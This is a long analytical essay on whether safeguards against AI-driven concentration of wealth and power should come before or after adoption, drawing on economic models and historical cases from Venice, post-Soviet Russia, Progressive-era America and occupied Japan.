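The model economy has many sectors, each of which can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. There is some chance of a "disaster", meaning that the new technology turns out to have many harmful uses. A disaster would damage every sector that uses the new technology, and some of those sectors could not switch back to the old one. The damage would be greater the more capable the new technology had become.

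A benevolent planner decides when each sector should switch. Before any disaster, the planner compares what the sector would gain today with what it might lose:

adopt if: extra output now > (chance of disaster now) × (chance of being unable to switch back) × (loss if unable to switch back)

Every year without a disaster makes one less likely. For example, if the initial chance of disaster is 20% and the expected wait is 20 years if one is coming, the chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40. Sectors with low potential damage should therefore adopt first, and the others should follow as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves at 2.6% a year.

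In the paper, full adoption takes almost 60 years if the technology improves at 3.8% a year. Faster improvement can justify slower adoption because the potential damage also grows faster, and because the distant future becomes so valuable that a short delay matters little by comparison. This holds only when the damage would exceed the output from using the technology. With smaller damage, faster improvement justifies faster adoption.

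These long periods depend on the model's inputs. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back, and that damage would be one to five times a sector's output. They also start the new technology at the same quality as the old one, so early adopters gain almost nothing. A technology that was already much better would justify quicker adoption. They call the paper a first attempt and ask readers to treat its conclusions with caution.

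Private firms adopt too quickly in the model because they bear only part of the damage. A tax can correct this by charging each sector for the expected damage it would impose on others. If total damage in a sector would be four times output and the firm would bear half of that damage, the correct initial tax is about 71% of the sector's AI output, given 2.6% growth and the paper's other numbers. Regulators who know less about individual sectors can instead use what Acemoglu and Lensman call a regulatory sandbox, which lets low-risk sectors decide freely whether to adopt the technology and keeps it out of high-risk sectors until a set date.

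The model supports early regulation more than it supports waiting. It favors delaying the use of AI, with taxes and bans in place while the danger is still uncertain. But it does not settle whether safeguards against economic power must come first, because the damage it covers comes from how firms use AI. Acemoglu and Lensman give mass unemployment and disinformation that harms democracy as examples, but nobody in the model gains political influence by owning the technology. The planner stays in charge throughout, and no firm lobbies against a 71% tax. Acemoglu and Lensman leave the effects of market structure to future work. If each sector's adoption of AI also made AI suppliers better able to block later rules, the case for caution would probably be stronger, though the model cannot show by how much.

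Its treatment of learning is easier to dispute. It assumes that society learns about the danger at the same rate whether one sector uses AI or all of them do. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, shows that the conclusion can reverse if people learn about harms by using AI. Faster adoption then reveals the harms and brings the benefits sooner. Economic Policy's plain-language summary, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without deployment.

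This is a serious objection to slowing AI down until regulators understand it, but a weaker objection to limiting economic power. Gans finds that the case for speed is stronger when adoption may be reversible, and entrenched power is hard to reverse. Many safeguards would also leave people free to use AI and learn from it. A cap on political donations, for example, would not stop schools from trying AI tutors.

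Gans reaches a related conclusion about the direction of innovation. In many of his scenarios, tools that apply after harm occurs, especially legal liability, do better than restrictions imposed in advance. Liability needs a court that can identify a victim, measure the loss and make the company pay. That may work for a faulty medical AI system, but it is hard to see who would sue over a tax bill that never came to a vote. A company powerful enough to block the bill might also be able to weaken the liability law.

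### Early rules and the companies that help write them

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek out regulation and shape it for their own benefit, including for protection from new competitors. Suppose a safety rule costs every AI developer $20 million a year in tests, lawyers and paperwork. A company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $40 million would spend half. The rule could make the industry more concentrated even if everyone who voted for it wanted the opposite.

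Early rules may be especially vulnerable to industry influence. In *The political economy of artificial intelligence* (Washington Examiner), the economist and AI entrepreneur Sebastien Laye argues that lawmakers who lack expertise turn to the firms they want to regulate, and end up with "guardrails that double as moats". He compares this with the Dodd-Frank Act, the US banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, which he says entrenched the big banks because they could afford compliance departments and smaller ones could not. He gives no figures for that claim, so the comparison illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how large the effect is.

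Laye also reports that when he asked who was lobbying for lighter rules on AI, the answer was always the largest companies. This is consistent with Stigler, because a company can oppose most rules and still try to shape those it cannot stop. But it means that industry influence can also produce weak regulation. A government that postponed its rules to avoid capture might be doing what the largest companies wanted.

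Konwinski worries about closed access to research. He describes a policy under which Anthropic could quietly degrade its product's answers when users seemed to be training competing AI systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski stresses that the company had treated the decision as its own to make. No statute required the policy, so the case shows that private companies can restrict entry without help from early regulation.

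His preferred precedent is the internet. Telecom and computing companies had every incentive to close it, he writes, and it stayed open because of decisions that particular people made at critical moments. This supports acting early, but through open standards and public research instead of licences. He proposes a research commons with public and philanthropic money and computing power on the scale that leading companies use, though he concedes that its budget would not match those of the largest companies.

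Capture threatens some safeguards more than others. Licences and compulsory tests impose costs on everyone who enters the market, which large companies can absorb. A limit on campaign spending or a tax on very large fortunes places little burden on start-ups. Lawmakers can exempt small developers from costly tests, but companies may then stay just below the threshold, and large ones may lobby to raise it.

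Waiting reduces the risk of regulatory capture only if public expertise grows faster than private influence. Lawmakers may understand AI better in five years, but the companies may also have more money and employ more former officials. If the industry has narrowed from twenty competitors to three, fewer firms will have reason to object to rules that favour the leaders.

### A state strong enough to restrain the owners

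A government needs considerable power to stop AI companies from becoming too powerful. It may need to inspect data centres, see private accounts, block mergers and refuse permission to train a model. Whoever wins the next election inherits these powers, and so does anyone who seizes office unlawfully. An early safeguard could therefore concentrate power in the head of government instead of in companies.

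This danger grows if AI also means the government no longer depends on citizens' work and taxes. If the government controlled the country's most capable AI, the companies would no longer be an independent source of power that could rival it. On this view, private wealth helps protect democracy, even if its owners don't care about democracy.

Even if every power has a statute behind it, the statute can authorise officials to act arbitrarily, a warning from Friedrich Hayek that the legal scholar Scott Veitch cites in *Algorithmic A-Legality*. A law that let a minister close any data centre "in the public interest" would be valid but would restrain the minister very little. Temporary powers may also outlast the reason for them. In 1961, Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman found that British public spending rose in periods of crisis and did not fall back to its earlier level afterwards.

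But companies and governments do not always balance each other. Veitch points out that governments buy surveillance and security systems from the same technology companies that they regulate, and often use them on their own citizens. Both sides may then prefer secrecy. In 2021, the chief technology officer of Palantir, a data-analysis company, said the company aimed to become "the US government's central operating system". If officials and company owners need each other that much, a country could have both concentrated private wealth and an overly powerful executive branch.

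Even if companies were left alone, a head of government who wanted to control AI could use emergency powers, contracts or threats against them. It may be better to choose safeguards that give little discretion to any one official than to have none. A public dividend that pays every citizen the same amount leaves little room for favouritism, and a disclosure law gives information to voters as well as to ministers. An antitrust case that must be proved in an independent court is harder to misuse than a licence that a minister can withdraw.

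Such checks take time because courts hear appeals and legislatures argue over appointments. If they add two years to the safeguard lag, a rule that would have been in time may arrive too late. People who most fear company owners will want a shorter lag than people who most fear the state, but both groups face some trade-off between speed and checks.

### The claim that it is already too late

Veitch doubts that the order of events matters, partly because democracies' laws protect private property from voters. He quotes the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who judged that, despite universal suffrage, "American voters were powerless against owners". The conclusion resembles the case in Acemoglu and Robinson's 2008 model in which owners fully offset every formal limit on their power.

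He also sees a newer problem in autonomous AI systems. Companies at first develop AI within the law or through its loopholes, but he expects these systems to later act in ways that legal categories do not cover. An AI agent cannot fear prison and can move across borders quickly. He thinks authoritarian states would do no better, because they rely on punishment and loyalty, which do not work on software.

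The part about autonomous AI bears only indirectly on economic concentration. Although the threat of prison does not deter an AI agent, the companies that own it and their shareholders are still people or legal persons with property. Courts can fine them, legislatures can tax them, and regulators can refuse their mergers.

Veitch's general claim about democracy has to be reconciled with the fact that the law sometimes changes against powerful interests. He gives an example himself, that English law allowed a husband to rape his wife until the 1990s. He replies that an equivalent change for AI would require giving up property, rights and other foundations of capitalist law. That may be true of abolishing private control over AI, but it is much less plausible for a higher tax on fortunes or a limit on donations, which leave the right to own property in place. The America of the 1950s, as Krugman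 describes it, had steep taxes and robust antitrust policy under the same constitution that Polanyi criticised.

Even if Veitch is right about existing institutions, his argument supports seeking different safeguards soon rather than waiting. He calls for new thinking about institutions and expects delay to make matters worse. He warns that once society depends on AI, its suppliers will be too big to fail, as the banks were in 2008, and the public will have to rescue them.

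### Facts that would decide between the two views

Waiting for more information is sensible if governments have usually managed to limit great economic power after it formed, but risky if the owners of that power have usually blocked them. As the 37% threshold in the example above shows, even a moderate chance of being blocked can justify an early limit when the harm is large compared with the losses the limit causes. Some effects of concentration are also harder to reverse than others. A company's market share can fall within a few years if rivals catch up, while a government that has come to rely on a few companies for its tax revenue may need much longer to find other taxpayers.

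Waiting for evidence helps only if it arrives before owners entrench themselves. Evidence that takes three years to arrive is worth waiting for if entrenchment takes ten years, but too late if it takes two. Evidence about prices, profits and the number of competitors comes quickly. It takes longer to find out whether AI money changes what governments do, because that may require several elections and a record of which bills failed. If most of the useful evidence is slow to arrive, governments will have to decide before they have it.

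Researchers can more easily investigate who wrote early rules. They can compare a final law with the drafts that companies submitted, check which firms obtained exemptions, and count how many new competitors entered the market afterwards. Regulatory capture is much less of a concern if the largest companies fought the law and new firms keep entering. But if the largest companies supplied the text and few new firms entered afterwards, early action has strengthened the companies it was supposed to restrain.

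## Historical cases of economic power taking hold, and of safeguards that came late

In some historical cases, though not all, the owners of great economic power have blocked limits on it. Rich families in medieval Venice and rich businessmen in Russia in the 1990s gained enough political control to stop reforms that threatened them. In the United States, reformers won several important limits between 1904 and 1914, after the great industrial fortunes had formed. In Japan, a foreign army dissolved the leading family conglomerates after 1945 but left most of their large companies intact.

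### Venice, where early safeguards failed

Venice grew rich by trading between Western Europe and the eastern Mediterranean. In 1082 the Byzantine Empire, which needed naval help, gave Venetian merchants duty-free access to 23 of its ports. A successful voyage to Constantinople could earn a profit of more than 100%. Puga and Trefler argue in *International Trade and Institutional Change* that this trade first opened Venetian politics to more people and later let the richest families shut others out.

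A contract called the colleganza let people without money take part in Venice's overseas trade. An investor who stayed in Venice supplied the capital, and a travelling merchant traded the goods abroad. In the standard version, the investor received 75% of the profit and bore any loss of capital, while the merchant received 25%. A poor man with some skill and luck could become rich this way, and a growing number of newly rich families wanted a say in government.

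They won it well before the closure. From 1032 the city's ruler, the doge, could no longer appoint his successor. After a crowd killed a doge in 1172, leading merchant families created an elected parliament, the Great Council, and over the next twenty years they took away most of the doge's freedom to act alone. These rules restrained the ruler but not the richest merchants. The new council even reduced the popular assembly's role in choosing the doge.

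Puga and Trefler collected the 8,178 legible names on the council's surviving membership lists from 1261 to 1296 and grouped them into families. In the early 1260s, 21 families held half of the seats, but their share was falling. By the mid-1290s, 50 families that had held no seats at the start had 13% of them, and 47 of the original 162 families had dropped out of the council. The Falier family, which had produced two doges, fell from 6th place to 17th.

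The established families responded by trying to restrict membership of the council. Four motions failed between 1286 and 1296, and one passed on 28 February 1297. Men who had sat in the previous four years could now return with 12 votes from the Council of Forty, a smaller body that older families controlled. Most outsiders faced serious obstacles to joining. The council stopped electing new members in 1319. From 1323, a man could sit only if his father and grandfather had done so.

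Opponents had few peaceful options left. In 1300 a commoner named Boccono and 11 associates forced their way into the council chamber, and the authorities executed them all that night. An armed uprising in 1310 failed after a defector revealed it and a storm cut communications between the rebel groups. Puga and Trefler think the closure provoked these revolts, though other historians blame personal grievances or clan feuds.

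The ruling families responded with force and concessions. A secretive new body, the Council of Ten, hunted down the rebels and later formed its own police force. Meanwhile, the Great Council admitted 107 families that had held no seats in the mid-1290s, and its membership grew from about 415 to about 950.

Puga and Trefler explain this sequence with a simple model of revolt. Council members can close the council safely once

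(fighting strength of one member relative to one outsider) × (members' share of the population) > (share of the population that the closure harms)

Suppose 60% of the population is too poor to hope for a seat and stays out of the fight. If one member has the strength of three outsiders, the members win once they exceed 10% of the population, because they then outweigh the 30% in the middle. If better weapons or police made each member as strong as seven outsiders, 5% would be enough. Excluding outsiders from trade is more dangerous, because it harms the poor as well. At a strength of three, members would need to be 25% of the population to do it safely, which gives them a reason to admit some of the newly rich first. (The figures are invented, but the order of events matches the Venetian record.)

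Restrictions on trade followed. In the 1320s the state took over organising the galley convoys that carried the most valuable cargo and let only nobles bid to operate the ships. A law of 1324 barred merchants from shipping goods worth more than their assessed wealth. Puga and Trefler found 381 colleganza contracts from 1073 to 1342 in 2,833 commercial documents. Commoners took part in 51% of the contracts from 1241 to 1261 and 27% of those from 1310 to 1323, but in only one of the 34 from 1324 onwards. Their share also fell within a single notary's contracts, from 7 of 44 to 1 of 34, so a change in whose papers survived is unlikely to explain the drop.

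This evidence has limits. No colleganza contracts survive from 1262 to 1309, so nobody can tell how far commoners' position had already declined before the closure. The 1324 law also had other purposes, such as preventing tax evasion. Because Puga and Trefler designed the model to explain Venice, its fit with Venetian events is not an independent test.

The evidence that the winners kept their position is stronger. Puga and Trefler used 6,959 noble marriages from 1400 to 1599 to measure how closely each family was connected to other well-connected families. The best-connected tenth of families in the 1400s all came from the quarter that had held the most council seats before 1297. Twelve of them accounted for half of the shares in the galley trade between 1495 and 1529.

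Venice's established families took 11 years to pass their first restriction on council membership and another 26 to make membership hereditary. Until 1297, an ordinary vote could still defeat their efforts. By the 1320s, outsiders had no lawful way to reopen the council, and the hereditary republic lasted until 1797.

Venice doesn't fit a simple version of the institutions-first view well, because its parliament was already 125 years old when the richest families took it over. A defender of that view could fairly reply that the early rules restrained the wrong people, because nothing prevented a majority of the parliament from making its own seats permanent.

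### Russia, where owners came before the law

Russia's new fortunes came from state property, and they grew much faster than Venice's. The government began mass privatisation in 1992, distributing some shares to managers and workers and selling others at public auctions. By July 1994 it had turned 14,000 medium and large enterprises, about 70% of Russian industry, into joint-stock companies. Ownership was so dispersed among workers and outsiders that managers usually kept control.

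Few rules protected the other shareholders. Hoff and Stiglitz (2004) point out in *After the Big Bang?* that the government started selling state companies before it had working institutions for corporate governance. It adopted laws on shareholders' rights only in 1995 and 1996 and barely enforced them. In a 1999 survey, 73% of Russian firms disagreed that the legal system would uphold their contracts and property rights in a business dispute.

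Russia's most valuable state companies went to a few bankers and industrialists. Under the "loans for shares" scheme of 1995, banks lent the government money and held shares in state companies as security. The government did not repay the loans, so the banks could sell the shares, often to buyers connected to them. The group around Mikhail Khodorkovsky acquired the oil company Yukos this way. In Hoff and Stiglitz's account, the new owners obtained billions of dollars in assets at very low prices in exchange for helping President Boris Yeltsin win re-election in 1996. After the vote, Vladimir Potanin, the banker who had proposed the scheme, became a deputy prime minister. Mass privatisation had begun about four years earlier.

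#### The case for privatising quickly

Russia's reformers had serious reasons to privatise quickly. Managers were already taking money and goods out of state enterprises, so state property would not have been safe while parliament wrote better laws. Anatoly Chubais, who ran the privatisation programme, also feared that the Communists might return to power, and he wanted private ownership to be too widespread for them to reverse.

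Andrei Shleifer, an economist who advised the government on privatisation, and his colleague Robert Vishny argued more generally that new owners would want to protect their property and would therefore lobby for courts and commercial law. In a passage that Hoff and Stiglitz quote, they expected that institutions "would follow private property rather than the other way around", which is close to the opposite of the institutions-first view.

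Shleifer and Daniel Treisman argued in 2003 that weak investor protection and corruption were typical of middle-income democracies and, for parts of the nineteenth century, of the United States. Hoff and Stiglitz reply that legal historians describe much more secure contracts in nineteenth-century America. The comparison is still a fair argument for patience, because ten years is a short time to build a legal system.

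#### Why owners might not want the rule of law

Hoff and Stiglitz answer Shleifer and Vishny with a model in which each owner either builds up a company or strips its assets. Owners who build want the rule of law because they need enforceable contracts to profit from their investments, while those who strip assets don't need it and may find it an obstacle. As more owners strip assets, the rule of law becomes less likely, which makes building less attractive to everyone else.

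In their numerical example, building a company pays 1 under the rule of law and 0.25 without it. Stripping its assets pays between 0 and 1, depending on the owner's skill. If x is the share of owners who strip assets, the chance of getting the rule of law is (1 − x)².

If no owner strips assets, the rule of law is certain and building a company is the best choice for everyone. But if 10% of owners strip, the chance of the rule of law falls to 81% and the expected payoff from building falls to about 0.86. Roughly 14% of owners can then do better by stripping, and when they do, the payoff from building falls again. This continues until two thirds of owners strip. The chance of the rule of law is then one in nine, the expected payoff from building is 0.33, and only owners who are poor at stripping still build. Every owner would have been at least as well off if all of them had built companies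 under the rule of law.

With other inputs, the model can produce a stable outcome in which owners demand good laws, so it does not prove that fast privatisation had to fail. But it shows that owning property is not enough to make people want the rule of law. Owners could also send their money abroad, where foreign courts would protect it. Capital flight from Russia averaged more than $15 billion to $20 billion a year between 1995 and 2001, or about 5% of GDP.

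Hoff and Stiglitz assume that no owner is powerful enough to get special treatment from the state, a condition they regard as favourable to the rule of law. Russia's richest businessmen were that powerful. The model also concerns laws that would have benefited owners as a group. Antitrust rules and wealth taxes would cost some owners a great deal, so there is less reason to expect owners to ask for them.

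#### Early winners and unfinished reforms

In the early 1990s, many economists expected the losers from market reform, such as unemployed workers and pensioners, to vote it down before its benefits arrived. Hellman (1998), in *Winners Take All*, found that the more serious opposition in post-communist countries came from people who had already gained from reform. Some state managers, for example, profited by buying oil at subsidised domestic prices and selling it abroad at world prices. They welcomed the freeing of trade, which let them do this, but had strong reason to block the freeing of domestic prices, which would have ended their profits.

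Hellman compared countries by how far they had freed prices, trade and business entry. Governments that faced frequent elections had reformed most, the opposite of what we would expect if people who lost out from reform were the main danger to it. By the end of 1995, countries in the two groups that had reformed most had changed their chief executive more than three times on average, while the others averaged no more than one change. Voters in six of the leading reform countries removed reform governments, but hardly any of the reforms were reversed.

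Countries that stopped partway had the worst results:

| Extent of reform | 1994 output as a share of 1989 output | Rise in income inequality, 1987–88 to 1993–94 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced | 83% | 18% |
| High intermediate | 65% | 43% |
| Low intermediate | 57% | 53% |
| Slow | 72% | 30% |

The inequality column shows the rise in the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality. Russia's coefficient doubled, and the richest fifth's share of income rose by 20 percentage points.

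Hellman concluded that the best way to restrain the winners was to give the losers more political influence. Reform went further in countries with stronger political rights (a correlation of 0.78) and in those with broader coalition governments (0.72). He cautioned that these patterns do not establish causes. Poland and the Czech Republic differed from Central Asia in many ways besides their elections, and a third factor could have produced both more democracy and more reform.

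In Hellman's evidence, the advanced reformers made many changes quickly and at the same time, and their economies shrank least, so the evidence does not favour slow reform. The danger came from creating large private gains and then leaving the rules half-finished. A comparable mistake with AI might be to give companies subsidies, land and exemptions straight away while postponing rules on competition and political spending.

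The Russian businessmen soon lost their political power. After Vladimir Putin became president in 2000, two owners of major television networks soon left the country, and police arrested Khodorkovsky in 2003. The state then took over most of Yukos. The businessmen had been powerful enough to stall reform, but the presidency was stronger. Control moved from a few rich men to a ruler whom voters had less and less ability to remove, so this was not a democratic safeguard. The Russian case therefore also supports the warning that a head of government may be a greater danger than company owners.

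### The United States, where safeguards came late and worked for a time

American fortunes of the late nineteenth century came from railways, oil, steel and finance. John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil controlled about 90% of the country's oil refining by around 1880. Mordecai Kurz, an economist at Stanford, writes in Project Syndicate that between 1895 and 1904 more than 2,000 firms merged into 157 large conglomerates, which left a powerful monopolist in nearly every sector.

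Americans had worried about such power long before large industrial companies appeared. In an 1816 letter quoted in a New Republic essay, Thomas Jefferson hoped to "crush in its birth the aristocracy of our monied corporations". As a Virginia legislator, Jefferson had also written laws against inheritance practices that kept great estates intact. But when those companies appeared, the country had no federal antitrust law, no permanent income tax and no federal limit on corporate campaign donations. It did have competitive elections, a free press and independent courts, although Southern states were taking the vote away from most Black citizens.

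The companies could influence politics in several ways. State legislatures chose US senators, so a company that could sway a legislature could help select a senator. In the 1896 presidential election, banks and corporations helped William McKinley outspend William Jennings Bryan several times over. Judges also tended to read federal powers narrowly.

#### From the Sherman Act to the Clayton Act

Congress passed the Sherman Act in 1890 with only one vote against it. The act outlawed monopolisation and agreements "in restraint of trade", but left the courts to interpret those terms. In 1895 the Supreme Court ruled that the act did not apply to a company that controlled nearly all of the country's sugar refining, because refining was manufacture and not commerce. The government brought fewer than twenty cases in the act's first eleven years, and Congress did not set aside money for enforcement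 until 1903.

The merger wave came during this gap between the law and its enforcement, and the Sherman Act may even have encouraged it. In the late 1890s, the Supreme Court struck down price-fixing agreements between separate companies, while the sugar ruling suggested that a single merged company would be safe. New Jersey had also changed its law to let one corporation own shares in others, which made mergers easier.

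In 1894 Congress imposed a 2% tax on incomes above $4,000, which only a small minority of people earned. The Supreme Court struck it down the following year by five votes to four. Together with the sugar case, this looked very much like entrenchment, because Congress had passed two limits on concentrated wealth and the courts had left one with little effect and voided the other.

The blockage ended over the next two decades. In 1904 the Supreme Court ruled for President Theodore Roosevelt's government and ordered the breakup of a holding company that combined competing railways. Congress banned corporate contributions to federal campaigns through the Tillman Act of 1907, after a New York investigation revealed that life-insurance companies had given policyholders' money to political parties. In 1911 the Supreme Court split Standard Oil into 34 companies. Two constitutional amendments in 1913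 authorised a federal income tax and let voters elect senators directly. In 1914 the Clayton Act restricted anticompetitive mergers and several other practices, and Congress created the Federal Trade Commission to help enforce the rules.

These safeguards had long lags:

| Safeguard | First serious step | Took effect | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-up of the leading industrial monopoly | Sherman Act, 1890 | Standard Oil ruling, 1911 | 21 |
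| Direct election of senators | House of Representatives approves an amendment, 1893 | Seventeenth Amendment, 1913 | 20 |
| Lasting federal income tax | Tax law of 1894 | Sixteenth Amendment and new tax law, 1913 | 19 |
| Ban on corporate donations to federal campaigns | Elihu Root proposes a ban in New York, 1894 | Tillman Act, 1907 | 13 |

The 13-year figure understates the delay, since no federal agency existed to enforce campaign-finance law until the 1970s. Other safeguards also did less than they seemed to. Standard Oil had already lost much of its market share to competitors by the time it was broken up in 1911, and Rockefeller grew richer afterward because shares in the successor companies rose. The top rate of the 1913 income tax was only 7%. It reached 77% in 1918, when the government needed money for the First World War.

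#### Why late safeguards were possible

Votes probably mattered most. Farmers in the South and West, who paid high railway rates and tariffs, elected many of the members of Congress who supported antitrust law and the income tax. By the 1912 presidential election, all three leading candidates promised to act against or regulate monopolies, and the socialist Eugene Debs won about 6% of the vote.

Voters could also get around the Senate, which had little wish to change how its own members were chosen and for years ignored the House's proposals for direct election. States began to hold primaries or referendums in which voters named their preferred senator, and legislatures agreed to follow the result. As many as 29 states had some such arrangement by 1912, so many of the senators who voted on the Seventeenth Amendment had, in effect, already been chosen by voters.

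The press kept public attention on the issue. Ida Tarbell's investigation of Standard Oil appeared in *McClure's Magazine* from 1902 to 1904, and *Cosmopolitan* published the series "The Treason of the Senate" in 1906. Both magazines could sell such stories to a large national readership, and neither belonged to the companies it attacked.

Wealthy and powerful people were also divided. Independent oil producers had fought Standard Oil for decades, and merchants who shipped goods by rail wanted lower rates. Some conservatives miscalculated. In 1909 Nelson Aldrich, the leading Republican in the Senate, accepted a constitutional amendment on income tax, partly to head off an immediate tax bill. He expected too few states to ratify it, but enough did within four years.

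Employers' dependence on workers also helped, though its effect on these particular laws is harder to trace. Union membership rose from under half a million in 1897 to about two million in 1904, and strikes frightened politicians into taking reform seriously. When coal miners struck for five months in 1902, cities faced a winter without heating, and Roosevelt pushed the mine owners into arbitration. But workers did not simply dictate the reforms. The government had sent troops against striking railway workers in 1894, and in 1908 the Supreme Court applied the Sherman Act to a union boycott.

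#### Whether the gains lasted

Kurz credits the Progressive reformers and Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal of the 1930s with defeating an oligarchy and bringing a long period of shared prosperity. In his Project Syndicate essay, he argues that this period ended in 1981 with a return to laissez-faire policy. By his measure, monopoly profits reached 31% of corporate income in the first Gilded Age and are about 25% in the present one.

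The Sherman Act stayed in force, but judges changed how they interpreted it. Kurz blames the economist Aaron Director and the legal scholar Robert Bork, who persuaded judges in the late 1970s that antitrust law should protect consumers only from high current prices. A company could then buy potential rivals or build other barriers to competition, as long as prices did not rise straight away. In 2004 the Supreme Court described charging monopoly prices as an important part of the free-market system. If Kurz is right, the safeguards of 1914 lasted almost seventy years before they were weakened by a change in interpretation that voters could easily miss.

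Some of his argument goes further than the evidence. The Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision let companies spend independently on elections but left the ban on direct corporate donations to candidates in place, so his claim that it removed all restraints on the use of corporate wealth in elections is too strong. His profit figures also depend on how he separates monopoly profits from ordinary returns on capital. He acknowledges that automation and globalisation increased inequality after 1980, so a change in antitrust policy can account for only part of the rise.

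### Japan, where outsiders imposed the limits

Japan's great fortunes belonged to the zaibatsu, family-owned conglomerates that combined banks, mines, factories and trading companies. Some of the largest had grown by buying mines and shipyards that the government sold cheaply in the 1880s. By 1945 the four largest, Mitsui, Mitsubishi, Sumitomo and Yasuda, controlled about a quarter of the capital of all Japanese companies.

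Japan had no antitrust law to restrain the zaibatsu, and a 1931 law encouraged cartels. The zaibatsu financed the main political parties, with Mitsui close to one and Mitsubishi close to its rival. Men without property gained the vote only in 1925, and within a decade military leaders had pushed the parties aside. The conglomerates profited from war production, but they did not control the army and often had to bargain with it.

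The American occupation authorities considered the zaibatsu partly responsible for Japan's militarism. In November 1945 they approved a plan to dissolve the holding companies through which the zaibatsu families controlled their businesses. A commission took over the shares of 83 holding companies and 56 family members and sold them to employees and the public. The families received bonds that inflation soon made nearly worthless. Japan's parliament passed an antimonopoly law in 1947, while the country was still occupied. Family control ended within about two years of the first plan, while comparable American measures had taken about twenty years.

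Early in 1948 the occupation authorities listed 325 large companies for possible break-up. But the Cold War had begun, American taxpayers were paying to support Japan, and critics in the United States complained that the programme was hurting Japan's economy. The authorities scaled the programme back, and fewer than twenty companies had to reorganise. The big banks remained whole, and many former zaibatsu companies regrouped around them by buying one another's shares. After the occupation ended in 1952, Japan's government loosened the antimonopoly law.

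The families never recovered control, however, and a ban on pure holding companies lasted until 1997. This suggests that a safeguard can outlast the people who imposed it if it has already broken up its opponents' power. But the occupation authorities did not answer to Japanese voters, and they could act quickly because Japan had lost a war. Citizens of the countries leading in AI cannot count on an outside power to do the same, and few would want one to.

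### Limits of the comparison

Four famous cases can't be used to estimate how often safeguards fail, because historians write about cases for their outcomes, such as the closing of Venice's council or the passage of the Progressive Era reforms. A sample that included Norway, or companies whose charters expired on a fixed date, might give a different impression. So might one that included countries where nobody proposed a safeguard because the owners had already made it hopeless.

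The institutions-first view can also become circular if its defenders say that American industrialists were never entrenched because reformers eventually beat them. If every successful reform proves that entrenchment had not yet happened, no evidence can count against the view. It is fairer to judge entrenchment by what people could see at the time. In 1895, an American who had just seen the Supreme Court strike down the income tax and rule for the sugar trust would have had good reason to think the owners could block reform, but would have been wrong about the next twenty years.

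The causes are hard to separate because many things changed together. Between 1890 and 1914 the United States had a growing press, rising union membership, an expanding economy and several close elections. The reforms might or might not have happened if one of these had been missing. Russia privatised rapidly amid hyperinflation and the collapse of the Soviet state, after 74 years of Communist rule, so the order in which it built its institutions cannot explain all its troubles.

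Choosing when each period starts and ends also involves judgement. The lag in American antitrust enforcement is 21 years if it ends with the Standard Oil ruling, but 14 if it ends with the railway case of 1904. Venice's closure took 11 years from the first motion to the first successful restriction, or more than two centuries if counted from the trade privileges of 1082. The cases are more useful for showing how owners gain or lose control than for predicting how long it will take.

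### Whether the American conditions would hold with weaker workers

If AI meant that companies no longer needed most workers, a strike like the 1902 coal strike would not force a president to act. But the American campaigns for antitrust law, direct Senate elections and the income tax relied less on strikes than on votes, journalism and divisions among property owners, and AI could leave those in place. This suggests that late safeguards would become harder to win but not impossible.

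But the remaining conditions depend partly on people's economic position. The farmers and shopkeepers who opposed the railways could pay for newspapers, organisations and campaigns from their own incomes. People who lived on payments from the state or from AI companies might not be able to do this, and they would have more to lose by angering whoever paid them.

The press is also in a different position. *McClure's* was independent of Standard Oil, whereas Kurz notes in a Project Syndicate essay that one billionaire controls the social media company X and another controls Meta. A modern Tarbell could still publish her findings, but she might need a company with an interest in the subject to reach readers. Rivalry between AI suppliers and their business customers seems more likely to survive. Yet the customers may want only cheaper AI for themselves, and Venice's rulers showed how a dominant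 group can win over its most dangerous rivals by admitting them to its ranks.

The vote would still be the strongest protection, as long as elections stayed competitive and the state obeyed the result. That was the main difference between the United States and Venice, where people shut out of the council had no election in which to challenge their exclusion and had to risk a revolt. If AI made surveillance and policing more effective, each insider in Puga and Trefler's model would have more fighting strength, and a smaller group could then safely ignore those it excluded.

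Speed may be a greater problem than the loss of any one condition. In the earlier calculation, a group that starts with 5% of a country's wealth becomes entrenched when it reaches 25%. A safeguard that lags by 20 years, as the American ones did, arrives in time only if g is below about 0.09, which means that the ratio between the group's wealth and everyone else's grows by less than about 10% a year. American reformers had time to lose in court in 1895, build a larger coalition and amend the Constitution in 1913. At a g of 0.2, the group would reach 25% in about nine years, half the time between that court loss and the amendment.

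## Cross-country statistics on sudden wealth, inequality and democracy

Statistics from many countries are a better guide than a few famous cases to how often owners of new wealth gain political control. No country has yet received a windfall from advanced AI, so the nearest comparison is oil, which made dozens of governments much richer in the twentieth century. Some of those countries were already democracies when the money arrived and others were not, so researchers can study whether having democracy first made a difference.

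### Oil and dictatorship

Governments usually become more democratic as their countries grow richer, but oil wealth seems to be an exception. The "political resource curse" is the claim that income from oil and minerals helps dictators stay in power. A ruler with oil money can keep taxes low and public spending high, which gives people less reason to demand a say in government. He can also pay soldiers and police to suppress those who still demand one. The "intelligence curse" argument applies much the same logic to AI.

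Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found a strong association between oil exports and authoritarian rule, in the Middle East and elsewhere. Exports of other minerals had a similar association, but exports of other commodities did not. That difference fits the theory, since a government can take over the income of one mine more easily than that of ten thousand farms.

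A correlation like this can mislead, because a dictatorship that frightens away manufacturers may have little to export except oil, and so would look "cursed" even if oil did no political harm. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to rule out such explanations by comparing each country with itself over time, using data going back to 1800. This method removes the influence of any national characteristic that stays the same. They found no sign that rising oil income made countries less democratic. They also examined 53 resource-reliant countries one by one. Only eight tended to be less democratic when their resource income was higher, while 19 tended to be more democratic and 26 had no clear pattern.

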